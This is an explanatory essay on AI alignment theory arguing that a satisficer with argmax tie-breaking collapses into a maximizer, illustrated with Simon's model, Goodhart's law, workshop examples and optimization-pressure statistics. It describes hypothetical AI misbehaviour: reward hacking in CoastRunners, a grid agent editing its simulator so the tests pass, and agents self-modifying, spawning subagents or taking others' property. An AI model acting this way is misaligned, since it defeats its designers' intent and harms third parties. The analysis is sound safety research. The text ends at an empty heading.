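# Why a satisficer with argmax tie-breaking collapses into a maximizer

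## What a satisficer is and what its rule leaves undecided

A satisficer accepts any option that scores at or above a threshold, whereas a maximizer looks for the highest-scoring option. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon formalized the idea in 1955 to describe how people choose with limited time and information, and named it a year later by blending "satisfy" and "suffice". AI safety researchers have since taken it up because an agent that stops at "good enough" might avoid the extreme plans they expect from an agent that never stops improving its score. But a threshold only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, so the agent needs another rule to pick one of the acceptable options. If that rule picks the option with the highest value on a second score, the agent is maximizing that score among the acceptable options.

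### Maximizers, proxies and Goodhart's law

An option is anything the agent can choose, such as an action, a plan, or a policy, which fixes in advance what to do in every situation. Utility, written U, is the number the agent assigns to an option on its main criterion. When an option's result is uncertain, U is the expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has a utility of 30. The notation argmax U means the option or options with the highest utility, and a maximizer chooses one of them.

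Designers can seldom write what they want as a formula, so they give the agent a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the goal and can differ from it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned rewards at checkpoints learned to loop endlessly to collect them and never finished the race. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats this case as the standard illustration of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized his observation into the familiar version of the law, which says that a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

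This happens because the agent selects on the proxy score, which is the true goal value plus a discrepancy. An option with a very high proxy score has a high goal value, a large discrepancy, or both. The harder the agent selects, the more it matters which of the two produces extreme values more often. If it is the goal, selecting harder keeps helping, but if it is the discrepancy, selecting harder eventually stops helping or, in worse cases, lowers the goal value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* draws this result from proofs that cover only particular families of probability distributions, and concedes that nobody can check in advance which case holds, because the goal has no formula to check against.

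*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing such a proxy does worse than a policy picked in complete ignorance, unless the proxy carries an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the value of one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) gives no information about the value of another. The paper also proves that some proxy beats the ignorant policy when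 the agent optimizes it only to a limited degree. The limit is a penalty for straying from a baseline policy, so the theorem supports restraint in general, not thresholds in particular.

A threshold is still the simplest restraint to state. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. Its designers want it to paint the car and stop, without filling the galaxies with pink cars or working on "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". If any score at or above a threshold is good enough, the score gives the agent no reason to continue after reaching it.

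### Simon's model

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of the textbooks, who surveys every alternative and computes which is best, with a chooser whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. He aimed to reduce the computation needed to make a choice, and his model does not address choosers that are too powerful for their goals.

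In Simon's model, the chooser considers only some of the available alternatives. Each alternative has a set of possible outcomes, and each outcome has a payoff. Simon's main simplification is to allow only two payoffs, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, though he also tries three, for win, draw and loss. His example is a house owner who considers $15,000 an acceptable price, anything above it satisfactory and anything below it unsatisfactory. He calls the dividing line the aspiration level, a term from psychology.

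The chooser first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. In chess, this means looking for a move that leads to clearly won positions whatever the opponent replies, without grading every position on the way. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

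Simon considers the objection that a seller who would accept $16,000 would rather have $25,000. He replies that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He adds that the two-valued payoff can approximate a finer utility that flattens out quickly.

The two steps do not guarantee that a satisfactory alternative exists, or that there is only one. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) also point this out when they restate the model in *Simon's bounded rationality*. Simon adds rules to deal with both problems. To single out one alternative, he relies on the order of search. The chooser examines alternatives one after another and takes the first satisfactory one. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate.

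Simon lets the aspiration level rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Repeated failure therefore lowers the level until a satisfactory alternative exists. The chooser can also widen the set of alternatives it considers, and Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its standards. When the level rises, fewer alternatives remain satisfactory, which produces what he calls "near-uniqueness".

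Search order and a moving threshold therefore determine the choice, so Simon needed no separate tie-breaker. But this depends on the setting. He admits in the paper that he cannot predict which mating move the chess player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine moves. And the arrival of buyers determines the order of offers only when they come one at a time. If several offers above the acceptance price arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest, which means he maximizes among the acceptable offers.

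An AI system that can score thousands of plans side by side is in the same position as the seller who has several offers at once. The moving threshold does not transfer well either. An agent that easily finds satisfactory options would keep raising its threshold, and once the threshold reaches the highest attainable utility, only the options in argmax U meet it.

### The acceptable set

Suppose, then, that the threshold stays at a fixed number t, and let X be the set of all options open to the agent. The acceptable set is

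A = { x in X : U(x) ≥ t },

which contains every option with a utility of at least t. A satisficer takes some member of A. If t lies above the highest utility available, A is empty and the rule gives no answer. If t equals the highest utility, A is the same set as argmax U, and the satisficer is a maximizer. As t falls from there A can only grow, and it never loses the options in argmax U. Whatever a maximizer of U would do is thus always among the things a satisficer may do, so long as anything is acceptable at all.

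One can also write satisficing as a kind of maximizing. Define a function f on options:

f(x) = 1 if U(x) ≥ t, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

When at least one option is acceptable, the highest value of f is 1, and argmax f is the acceptable set. In this sense, every satisficer maximizes f. This description is correct but doesn't help predict the agent's choice, because f gives all acceptable options the same score. If five plans have utilities of 4, 7, 9, 12 and 300 and the threshold is 8, f assigns 0 to the first two and 1 to the other three, so the plan worth 9 ties with the plan worth 300. With a threshold of 400, all five plans would score 0 and tie, so even the worst would maximize f.

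Ordinary maximizers can face ties too. Marklund and colleagues include a tie-break in the definition of their maximizing agent. They number all possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent takes the lowest-numbered one among the best, then the lowest-numbered policy that produces it. The tie-break usually matters little for a maximizer, since tied options are equally good by U and are often few. For a satisficer, the tie covers the whole acceptable set, which may include most of what the agent can do if the threshold is modest.

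### Three meanings of "good enough"

So far t has been a threshold on expected utility, but people also use "satisficer" for agents that work differently. A participant in the online discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* says that the word, unlike "expected utility maximizer", has no standard definition. Three rules are easy to confuse, and a single gamble shows how they differ.

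Let the value of an outcome be the number of paperclips produced, and let the threshold be 100. The gamble produces 10,000 paperclips with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. The alternative produces 100 for certain.

Simon's 1955 rule applies the threshold to outcomes. An option passes only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory. The sure option therefore passes, and the gamble fails because it has a one-in-ten chance of yielding nothing. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* also lists a looser version, in which an option passes if its chance of falling below the threshold is no greater than a small number ε. The gamble would pass with ε at 0.1 and fail with ε at 0.05.

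A threshold on expected utility tests only the average. The gamble's expected output is 9,000 and the sure option's is 100, so both meet the threshold and the rule does not choose between them. Simon's draft includes this rule alongside the ones about outcomes.

A capped utility counts paperclips up to 100 and ignores the rest, and the agent then maximizes the expected value of the capped count. The gamble is now worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the sure option 100, so the agent takes the sure option. On this pair the cap and Simon's strict rule lead to the same choice. They come apart if the sure option yields 95 paperclips and not 100:

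| Rule | Gamble against a sure 100 | Gamble against a sure 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome must reach 100 | Sure option only | Neither |
| Expected output must reach 100 | Either | Gamble only |
| Maximize expected output capped at 100 | Sure option (100 against 90) | Sure option (95 against 90) |

The capped agent maximizes E[min(u, t)], while a threshold on expected utility corresponds to min(E[u], t), where u is the value of an outcome, E is the expected value and t is the threshold. The first formula caps each outcome before averaging, which gives 90 for the gamble, while the second averages first and gives 100. The discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* opens with this distinction and a warning that the capped agent is still a maximizer, with the usual problems of one.

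*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, illustrates those problems, though its main argument is about what such an agent would do to itself. Armstrong compares agents that assign one unit of utility to each paperclip and have a target of 9. With a threshold on expected utility, the agent stops once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a cap on utility, it keeps recounting the paperclips it already has, because each recount removes a little more doubt.

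Arbital makes the same point with the pink car. Let utility be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 then ranks above one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so an agent that can always raise this probability slightly by using a little more energy never has reason to stop. The function f also takes only the values 1 and 0, but it assigns them to whole options after the agent averages over outcomes, so the acceptable options tie. The pink-car utility assigns them to outcomes before the averaging, so it ranks options by their chance of success.

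The threshold on expected utility is therefore the version with a real claim to being mild, and the collapse argument is about this version. It removes the agent's incentive to chase ever smaller gains but does not forbid chasing them. In Arbital's example, if a 0.95 chance of a pink car is good enough, so is a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme its means.

### The agent with the button

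The participant who found no standard definition wondered which option a satisficer would take if all its options cleared the threshold. They suggested that it might take the one with the least expected utility, but immediately doubted that this would give sensible behaviour.

In 2015 Armstrong returned to satisficers and argued that their real problem is that their behaviour is undefined. He wrote that people picture them as agents that do the minimum required to reach a goal, but that nobody has specified what "minimum required" means.

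His example is an agent whose utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it builds, with deliberately bizarre changes to the formula beyond 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips. Its goal is an expected utility of at least 0.5. In one minute it will be able to press a button that creates a single paperclip. One paperclip has a utility of 1, so pressing the button is enough, and the changes beyond 10¹⁰⁰ don't affect whether the agent meets its goal.

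Many other plans also end with the button pressed. In the minute before, the agent could rewrite itself as a dedicated button-presser, which is roughly what people mean when they call a satisficer safe. It could turn itself into a maximizer of its own utility, which would still press the button. It could become a maximizer of almost any other quantity v, since, as Armstrong notes, either maximizing v or minimizing it will generally leave the button pressed. It could break out, send off a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these plans clear 0.5, and the satisficer's rule does not rank the harmless one above the one that converts the universe. Armstrong concluded that the designer has to deliberately put in any behaviour they want beyond clearing the threshold, including minimal impact.

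## Writing out the full choice rule to see what the agent maximizes

Armstrong's paperclip agent accepts any plan that ends with the button pressed but carries out only one, so its program needs some way to choose. If the programmer wrote no rule for ties, the choice depends on the order in which the search returns its results. A satisficer's full choice rule therefore has two steps. The agent collects the acceptable set, then takes the member with the highest tie-breaking score s, where s is any number that the agent or its code assigns to an option.

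A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that a step was missing, because an agent with two options above the threshold is indifferent between them and needs a tie-breaker.

An invented example shows how much this step matters. An agent runs a workshop and has to produce at least 100 units of a product. Its utility is the expected number of units, its threshold is 100, and it has five plans to choose from.

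| Plan | Output (U) | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 120 | 40 | 2 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 101 | 5 | 300 |
| E | 90 | 2 | 0 |

Harm is damage that the designer cares about but the agent does not measure. Plan D costs little because the agent takes materials that belong to someone else. Plan E falls short of 100 units, and the other four plans are acceptable. The agent takes plan C if ties go to the plan with the highest output, plan D if they go to the cheapest, and plan A if they go to the first in the list. The harm is therefore 1,000, 300 or 1, depending on a line of code that the designer may have considered a detail.

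### Breaking ties by utility

Suppose ties go to the option with the highest utility, so that s = U. A programmer can write this rule without noticing, by keeping the plans that score at least 100, sorting them by score and returning the top one. Arbital points out that this is tempting at many steps in an agent's reasoning, because taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy to program as taking a random high-ranking one.

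With this tie-breaker, the threshold has no effect on the choice as long as anything is acceptable. To prove it, let x* be an option with the highest utility of all, and let a be any acceptable option. Then

U(x*) ≥ U(a) ≥ t.

The first inequality holds because x* is the best option overall, and the second because a is acceptable. So x* is also acceptable. No acceptable option has higher utility than x*, because no option does. The best acceptable options are therefore the same as the best options overall, and the satisficer chooses exactly as a maximizer of U would.

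In the workshop, the agent takes plan C whether the threshold is 0, 100 or 500,000. The threshold affects its choice only above 1,000,000, where no plan is acceptable. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't make this agent milder. The proof also holds for any score that ranks options in the same order as U, such as revenue when every unit sells at the same price.

If the agent examines only some of its options, the proof applies to those, and the agent takes the best of them. Its mildness then comes entirely from the limits of its search. An agent that examines more options will find higher-scoring ones, and the threshold will not stop it from choosing them.

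### Breaking ties by another score

When s differs from U, the agent solves a constrained maximization problem:

maximize s(x) subject to U(x) ≥ t.

The threshold now matters because it removes options that might have a high s. In the workshop, let s be minus the cost. Plan E is the cheapest, but it isn't acceptable, so the agent takes plan D.

Speed is another natural choice for the tie-breaker s. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer usually wants to be satisfied quickly, which would settle most ties. The reply was an instance of the collapse argument, that such an agent is a maximizer after all because it minimizes the time until it is satisfied.

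The two steps can also be merged into one function. Let f(x) be 1 if U(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise, as before, and define

V(x) = 2 × f(x) + s(x) / (1 + |s(x)|).

The fraction maps every score to a value between −1 and 1 and preserves the order of the scores. For a score of zero or more it equals 1 − 1/(1 + s), which grows with s and approaches 1. For a negative score it equals −1 + 1/(1 + |s|), which grows as s rises towards zero. V is therefore strictly between −1 and 1 for an unacceptable option and strictly between 1 and 3 for an acceptable one, so every acceptable option ranks above every unacceptable one. Two acceptable options differ only in the fraction, so the one with the higher s ranks higher. Whenever at least one option is acceptable, a satisficer that breaks ties by s therefore chooses the same options as a maximizer of V.

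When s is minus the cost, V is about 1.167 for plan D, 1.024 for B, 1.020 for A, 1.0001 for C and −0.667 for E. Without the term 2 × f(x), plan E would rank first.

The two descriptions differ when no option is acceptable. The satisficer's rule then doesn't specify a choice, while V still ranks all the options by s. If the threshold were 2,000,000, a maximizer of V in the workshop would carry out plan E because it is the cheapest, even though it misses the threshold. A designer who implements the threshold as a large bonus gets this behaviour by default, so it is worth deciding explicitly what the agent should do when no option is good enough.

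Like f, V scores a whole option after averaging over its outcomes, so it is not generally an expected utility. A threshold on an expectation violates the independence axiom, which requires that an agent who prefers x to y also prefers a coin flip between x and z to one between y and z.

The workshop agent that breaks ties by expected cost violates the axiom with plans A, B and E. It prefers A to E because E falls short of 100 units, but mixing each plan with B by a fair coin flip reverses the preference. The flip between A and B yields 110 units on average at an average cost of 45, and the flip between E and B yields 105 units on average at an average cost of 21. Both flips clear the threshold, so the agent prefers the E and B flip because it is cheaper. No assignment of numbers to results can produce both preferences. This agent maximizes V without being an expected utility maximizer, so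 an argument that assumes expected utility maximization needs a separate check before it can be applied to such an agent. If s = U, the problem disappears, because V then ranks options exactly as U does.

### Breaking ties by list order

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that taking the first acceptable option, the rule Simon relied on, also amounts to maximization, even though it seems to involve no score. They describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one whose quality reaches her aspiration level. If nobody does, she hires the last candidate.

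Their proof constructs a ranking that the employer's choices maximize. The satisfactory candidates come first, in interview order. The unsatisfactory ones follow in reverse order, because an employer who finds nobody good enough ends up with the last person on the list. For example, suppose candidates a, b, c and d are interviewed in alphabetical order, their qualities are −1, −2, 1 and 3, and the aspiration level is 0. The ranking is then c, d, b, a. Candidate c ranks above the better candidate d only because c is interviewed earlier.

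The result assumes that the aspiration level and the order stay the same whichever candidates apply. The tie-breaking score is then the negative of an option's position in the list, so whatever determines the list's order also determines what the agent maximizes. If a planning program generates short plans before long ones, the first acceptable plan is the shortest acceptable plan. If it returns plans in descending order of estimated utility, the first acceptable plan is the one with the highest estimate, so the agent again maximizes its estimate of U. If the workshop's program listed the same plans from E to A, the agent would reject E and take D, causing a harm of 300 instead of the 1 it caused under the original order.

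### How far the agent goes

How much the threshold affects the choice depends on the tie-breaker. Moving the threshold in the workshop gives the following choices.

| Threshold | Ties by output | Ties by cost | Ties by list order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | C | E | A |
| 100 | C | D | A |
| 110 | C | B | B |
| 1,000 | C | C | C |

The column for output never changes. In the column for cost, the agent takes a plan close to the threshold whenever one is available, because plans that produce more generally cost more. Suppose the workshop could produce any quantity and every extra unit cost something. The cheapest way to make at least 100 units would then be to make exactly 100, since cutting back any larger plan would save money. When s falls as U rises, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest U that still meets the threshold.

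An agent of this kind does only the minimum required, so if it overestimates its output by 1%, it misses the target. It also cuts spending on anything that doesn't count towards U, even if the designer values it. Plan D clears the threshold by one unit and saves money at the expense of whoever owned the materials.

Whether the agent goes to extremes depends on s and on the options. With five fixed plans, it can do no worse than the worst of the five, and a designer who has vetted every option can accept almost any tie-breaker. The agent pursues s without limit only if it can always find another acceptable option with a higher s. An agent that composes its own plans and breaks ties by output can do this if it can always add another factory. An agent that breaks ties by lowest cost cannot improve on an acceptable plan that costs nothing, unless it can find one that earns money.

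An upper bound helps only if some option reaches it. V never exceeds 3, but mapping s into a bounded range did not change any of the agent's choices. The probability that a car is pink also cannot exceed 1, but the agent in Arbital's example keeps working because it can always raise that probability slightly. If there is always a better option, argmax s is empty and the formula doesn't select anything. A real agent runs out of time and takes the best option it has found, so giving it more time or computing power makes its choice more extreme.

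A designer might respond by choosing s deliberately, so that ties between acceptable plans go to the least harmful one. In the workshop, that is plan A. This works if the agent measures harm correctly. Arbital warns that an agent told to keep its impact low would push the measured impact as close to zero as it could, which tends to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. For example, if the workshop's measure of harm left out property taken without permission, plan D might appear harmless and be chosen.

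### What an observer can infer from the choices

Economists have studied the same two-step rule as a model of human choice. They call the set of options on offer a menu, and ask what someone who sees only the choices from various menus can learn about the criteria behind them. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, analyse a chooser who keeps the options that pass a threshold on one criterion and then maximizes another. With U for the criterion that the threshold applies to, s for the other one and M for the menu, the rule is

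maximize s(x) over the options x in M, subject to U(x) ≥ t(M).

The only difference from the workshop agent is that the threshold t(M) may vary from menu to menu.

If the threshold is fixed, an observer cannot tell from the agent's choices whether it is satisficing or maximizing a single score. Manzini and colleagues note that a chooser who maximizes one ranking and breaks its ties with another behaves like a chooser who maximizes a single ranking. A satisficer with a fixed threshold is such a chooser, because f is a ranking with only two levels. An observer who offered the cost-minimizing workshop agent every possible menu could work out that it ranks the plans D, B, A, C, E. That ranking fits both a threshold of 100 with ties broken by cost and a single score that puts the plans in this order.

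The observer can at least check whether a single ranking fits the agent's choices. Osborne and Rubinstein show that for a finite set of options, a chooser who picks one option from each menu is maximizing some strict ranking if and only if removing unpicked options never changes the choice. If the workshop agent takes plan D from all five plans and then takes plan B when only B and D are on offer, it has no fixed ranking.

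A threshold that varies with the menu can produce such behaviour. In an example from Manzini and colleagues, options x, y and z have values of 1, 0 and 2 on the thresholded criterion and 1, 1 and 0 on the tie-breaker. When the menu is x and y, the threshold is 1, and only x passes. When it is x and z, the threshold is 2, and only z passes. When it is y and z, the threshold is 0, both pass, and y wins on the tie-breaker. The chooser thus picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, a cycle that no single ranking can produce.

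Moving thresholds also let the observer tell the two criteria apart, provided the chooser sometimes treats several options from a menu as equally choosable. If x and y are both choosable from one menu, they must have the same tie-breaking score, since otherwise the lower-scoring one would have been eliminated. If x is choosable from another menu and y is present but not choosable, the tie-breaker cannot explain the difference, so y must have failed the threshold there, which means that U(x) > U(y). The observer can extend this reasoning along chains, because if x ties with y on one menu and y ties with z on another, all three have the same tie-breaking score.

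Manzini and colleagues prove that the two-step model fits a set of choices if and only if the comparisons of U inferred in this way never form a cycle. A small change to their example breaks this condition. Suppose the chooser makes the same three choices from pairs but treats x, y and z as equally choosable when all three are on offer. The tie-breaker then cannot explain any of the choices from pairs, so the model would require U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x).

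If the observer sees only one option chosen from each menu, the condition holds automatically and the model fits any behaviour. To prove this, pick any tie-breaking score s that gives every option a different value, and let U be −s. For each menu, set the threshold at the U of the chosen option. Every option that passes has at least that much U, so the chosen option has the highest s among them. Since s was arbitrary, someone who watches an AI system pick one plan at a time, and who allows for a threshold that shifts with the menu, cannot work out its tie-breaker from its choices alone.

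The observer needs further assumptions about how the threshold moves. Tyson (2008), in *Satisficing and Salience*, assumes that a chooser who can tell that one option is better than another on a large menu can also tell on any smaller menu that contains both. Small menus are therefore more reliable evidence of what the chooser values. In his model, U is what the chooser values and s is salience, or how strongly an option attracts attention. He illustrates the difference with a grid of money amounts. The largest payoff, $56, appears in two cells, but a reader may first notice a cell marked −$1,000 or one with "ten dollars" written out.

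In one of Tyson's examples, four options w, x, y and z have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and x is the most salient. When offered all four, the chooser can tell only that w is worse than the rest, so x, y and z pass the threshold. The chooser then takes x, the third best option, because it is the most salient of the three. When offered only x and z, the chooser sees that z is better and takes it. Under Tyson's assumption, an observer can attribute the choice of z to utility and the choice of x from the larger menu to salience.

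Tyson adds that because a satisficer's tied options differ in utility, a tie-breaker helps the chooser if it tends to agree with utility and harms the chooser if it tends to disagree. *Satisficing behavior with a secondary criterion* (Tyson, 2014) develops the model with a tie-breaker that stays the same across menus while the perceived preferences vary. Tyson suggests that the tie-breaker could also stand for surface characteristics or for positive action, the British term for favouring an under-represented group among comparably qualified candidates.

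The formula doesn't specify which of the two criteria matters more. Manzini and colleagues compare Tyson's approach with models of limited attention, in which the threshold only determines which options a shopper notices, for instance the few cheapest, and the shopper then maximizes true preferences among those. The shopper in those models should maximize in the second step, whereas in Tyson's model doing so can lead the chooser away from the best option. Likewise, an AI agent that filters its plans for safety and then maximizes usefulness follows the same rule as one that filters for usefulness and then maximizes speed, but the designer of the second agent may never have meant speed to matter that much.

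### The objection that everything maximizes something

If any behaviour maximizes some function, showing that a satisficer does so seems to establish very little. This objection comes from a wider debate about AI risk. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts a version by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who observes that even a creature that merely twitches is maximizing expected utility for some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument that, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximizing some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. The comment accepts this reasoning as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour.

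The function that makes the premise true is easy to define. *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* gives one for satisficers, which equals 1 in every world where the agent's actions match the satisficer's and 0 in every other world. The function's inventor dismisses it as uninteresting because it is not a compact utility to encode. It records the agent's behaviour in the form of a utility function, so nobody can write it out until they know what the agent does.

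The collapse argument makes a narrower claim, which could be false of a given agent. It concerns a particular score s and threshold t, which someone can read off the code or state in advance, then use to predict choices the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose the workshop gets a sixth plan, F, which makes 100 units at a cost of 4 and with a harm of 5,000. If the agent breaks ties by cost, as described, it must switch from plan D to plan F. If it doesn't switch, the description was wrong. The function that records past behaviour gives no prediction about plan F until the agent has chosen.

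Osborne and Rubinstein's treatment of ties shows that the objection depends on allowing them. If a chooser counts as a maximizer whenever no available option ranks higher than the chosen one, every pattern of choice qualifies, because the chooser could be indifferent between all the options. If the chosen option has to be the only best one, most patterns fail. With three options, a chooser who picks one option from each menu can behave in 24 ways, and only 6 of them maximize a ranking without ties. With five options, as in the workshop, only 120 out of about 310 billion do. Saying that a satisficer maximizes f is therefore nearly empty, since f leaves all the acceptable options tied, while saying that it maximizes V rules out almost every possible pattern of choice, as long as s doesn't leave many ties.

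The claim becomes empty again if its defender can adjust the threshold after seeing each choice, as the result about single choices shows. So anyone who describes an agent as a satisficer with a given tie-breaker must fix the threshold, or at least a rule for how it changes, before looking at the choices.

Shah's point still limits what we can conclude from calling an agent a "maximizer". An agent that takes the first acceptable plan from a fixed alphabetical list is a maximizer in the sense of the proof. But acquiring money or computers cannot move a plan up the alphabet, so the agent's tie-breaker gives it no reason to acquire them. An agent that breaks ties by output does have a reason to acquire them whenever they would let it produce more.

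## Estimating how hard a tie-breaking score pushes

To measure how an alphabetical tie-breaker differs from one that favours output, a designer can compare the agent's choice under each with a random draw in which every acceptable option is equally likely. The optimization pressure on a quantity, such as output or harm, is the difference between that quantity's expected value under the agent's rule and under the random draw. A tie-breaker can push its own score very high and still be harmless, as long as it puts no pressure on harm.

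### How high the best score gets

Suppose the tie-breaking scores of the acceptable options are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option chosen at random has an expected score of 0, but the agent chooses the highest-scoring option, whose expected score is about 1.54 with 10 options, 3.24 with 1,000 and 4.86 with 1,000,000.

This expected maximum has no exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it for n from 2 to 100 million as

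(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

For n = 1,000, ln(ln n) is 1.93, so the bracket is 1.342 and its fourth power is 3.24. For small sets, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n draws. The bell curve is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half that gap. With ten options, it is 3.078 / 2 = 1.54.

The maximum grows slowly under a bell curve because very high scores are rare. It grows much faster when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are less rare. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, a score exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the mean is 2. The expected maximum of n options is close to √(πn), which is about 56 for 1,000 options and 1,770 for 1,000,000. Going from a thousand options to a million raises the expected maximum by about 1.6 standard deviations under a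 normal distribution, but multiplies it by about 32 under this Pareto distribution.

### What the pressure does to harm

A high score is not a problem by itself. With 10,000 draws, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds an average maximum of 3.85 for a normal distribution and 49.7 for a log-normal one, whose values are the exponentials of normal ones. But taking exponentials preserves order, so an agent that breaks ties by the exponential of s picks the same option as one that breaks ties by s. The designer therefore has to look at how the choice of option affects harm.

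Suppose that harm is also standard normal and has a correlation of 0.3 with s. It can then be written as

harm = 0.3 × s + 0.954 × e,

where e is standard normal and independent of s. Choosing the highest s leaves the expected value of e at 0, so the expected harm is 0.3 times the expected maximum of s.

| Acceptable options | Expected s, normal | Expected harm, in standard deviations | Expected s, Pareto |
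|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 1,770 |

Severe harms become more common much faster than the average harm rises. A random draw has about a 0.13% chance of a harm above 3 standard deviations. The option with the highest s out of a million has an average harm of 1.46 standard deviations, but its chance of a harm above 3 is about 5%, roughly 40 times as high as for a random draw. If s has the Pareto distribution and each unit of s adds 0.3 to the expected harm, the expected harm is 0.6 for a random draw, while for argmax it is about 17 with 1,000 options and 530 with 1,000,000.

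The agent will rarely take the most harmful option. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that, unless two normally distributed traits are perfectly correlated, the chance that one option ranks highest on both falls towards 1/n as the number of options, n, grows. The option chosen for the first trait still has a higher second trait, on average, as n grows.

A tie-breaker can also push towards safety if its score is negatively correlated with harm. At a correlation of −0.3, the option chosen out of a million would have an expected harm 1.46 standard deviations below average.

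These figures assume independent scores, but plans that differ only in details have similar scores. If a component shared by all options accounts for three quarters of the variance in s, the pressure on s falls by half, because only the remaining quarter varies between options, and its standard deviation is half that of s. On the other hand, a planner with ten possible actions at each of six steps already has a million plans to compare.

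### Output and speed

An agent that breaks ties by its main score, U, optimizes U as hard as a maximizer does, whatever the threshold. Harm then rises with whatever large-scale production involves, such as acquiring materials and machines. If U is a proxy, the agent also selects for errors in U.

In the exchange under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reply says that an agent that wants to be satisfied quickly is really a speed maximizer. That is right about the form of the rule. The agent's score, the inverse of the time until it is satisfied, can also grow a great deal. If one machine needs 100 hours to make 100 units, 100 machines need one hour, so every extra machine improves the score. The agent also gains by skipping inspections or taking machines without waiting for permission. But a speed maximizer is not an output maximizer. Building a new factory usually takes longer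 than making 100 units with the machines at hand, so maximizing speed rules out many of the largest plans.

The thread also raises the problem of when the clock stops. An agent that stops once it is 90% sure of getting its ten paperclips may stop before it has made any. Its fastest option may therefore be to start a process that will probably make enough and leave it running. Nothing the process does later affects the time score. A designer who wants a fast agent should stop the clock only when the product is finished and everything the agent started has shut down.

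### Cost and effort

Breaking ties by picking the plan that uses the fewest resources is more plausibly safe, because it favours small plans. To the extent that harm comes from scale, plans that use fewer resources tend to do less harm, so comparing more plans makes the choice safer.

The weakness is that the agent reduces only the costs it counts. In the workshop, the cheapest plan relied on other people's materials. Moving a cost onto someone else lowers the measured cost as much as avoiding it does. A wider search makes both kinds of saving easier to find, and the designer cannot use the measured cost to tell them apart. Counting costs to others would help, but the designer would then have to list and price them. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that encoding "safe" for a satisficer is about as hard as writing a safe utility function.

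An effort score has a similar gap if it counts only the agent's own work. Armstrong points out that when a strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, turning into a maximizer that carries out the strategy is "the easier way to go". An agent that minimizes its own effort would also reduce that effort by handing the work to another system.

Charging the agent for deliberation has another effect, which the economist Mark Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, derives for a buyer in a car lot. The buyer pays a cost k to learn the value of each car. Looking at one more car is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement over the best car so far is at least k. The buyer should therefore stop at any car worth more than a level u*, defined by

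k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all u above u*,

where f is the distribution of values. The buyer thus behaves like a satisficer whose threshold comes from the cost of search. Dean assumes that the buyer knows f and learns nothing new about it along the way.

If the values are standard normal and k is 0.1, u* is about 0.90 and the buyer looks at five or six cars on average. If k falls to 0.001, u* rises to about 2.72 and the buyer looks at about 300. An AI agent under the same rule would become more selective whenever computing became cheaper, without any change to its code. Either a fixed threshold or a fixed limit on the number of options the agent may compare avoids this.

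### Least side effects

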